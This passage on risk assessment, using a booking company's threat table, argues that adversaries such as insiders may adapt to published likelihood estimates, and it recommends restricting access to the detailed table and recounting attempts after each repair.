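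Adversaries may also react to the repairs. Rozell mentions the argument that probability calculations can't account for terrorists who know about the assessment. Most of the booking company's adversaries will never see its table, but an employee might see it and choose a method listed as unlikely. The company should limit who can read the detailed version and count attempts again after each repair instead of assuming that the old rates still apply.
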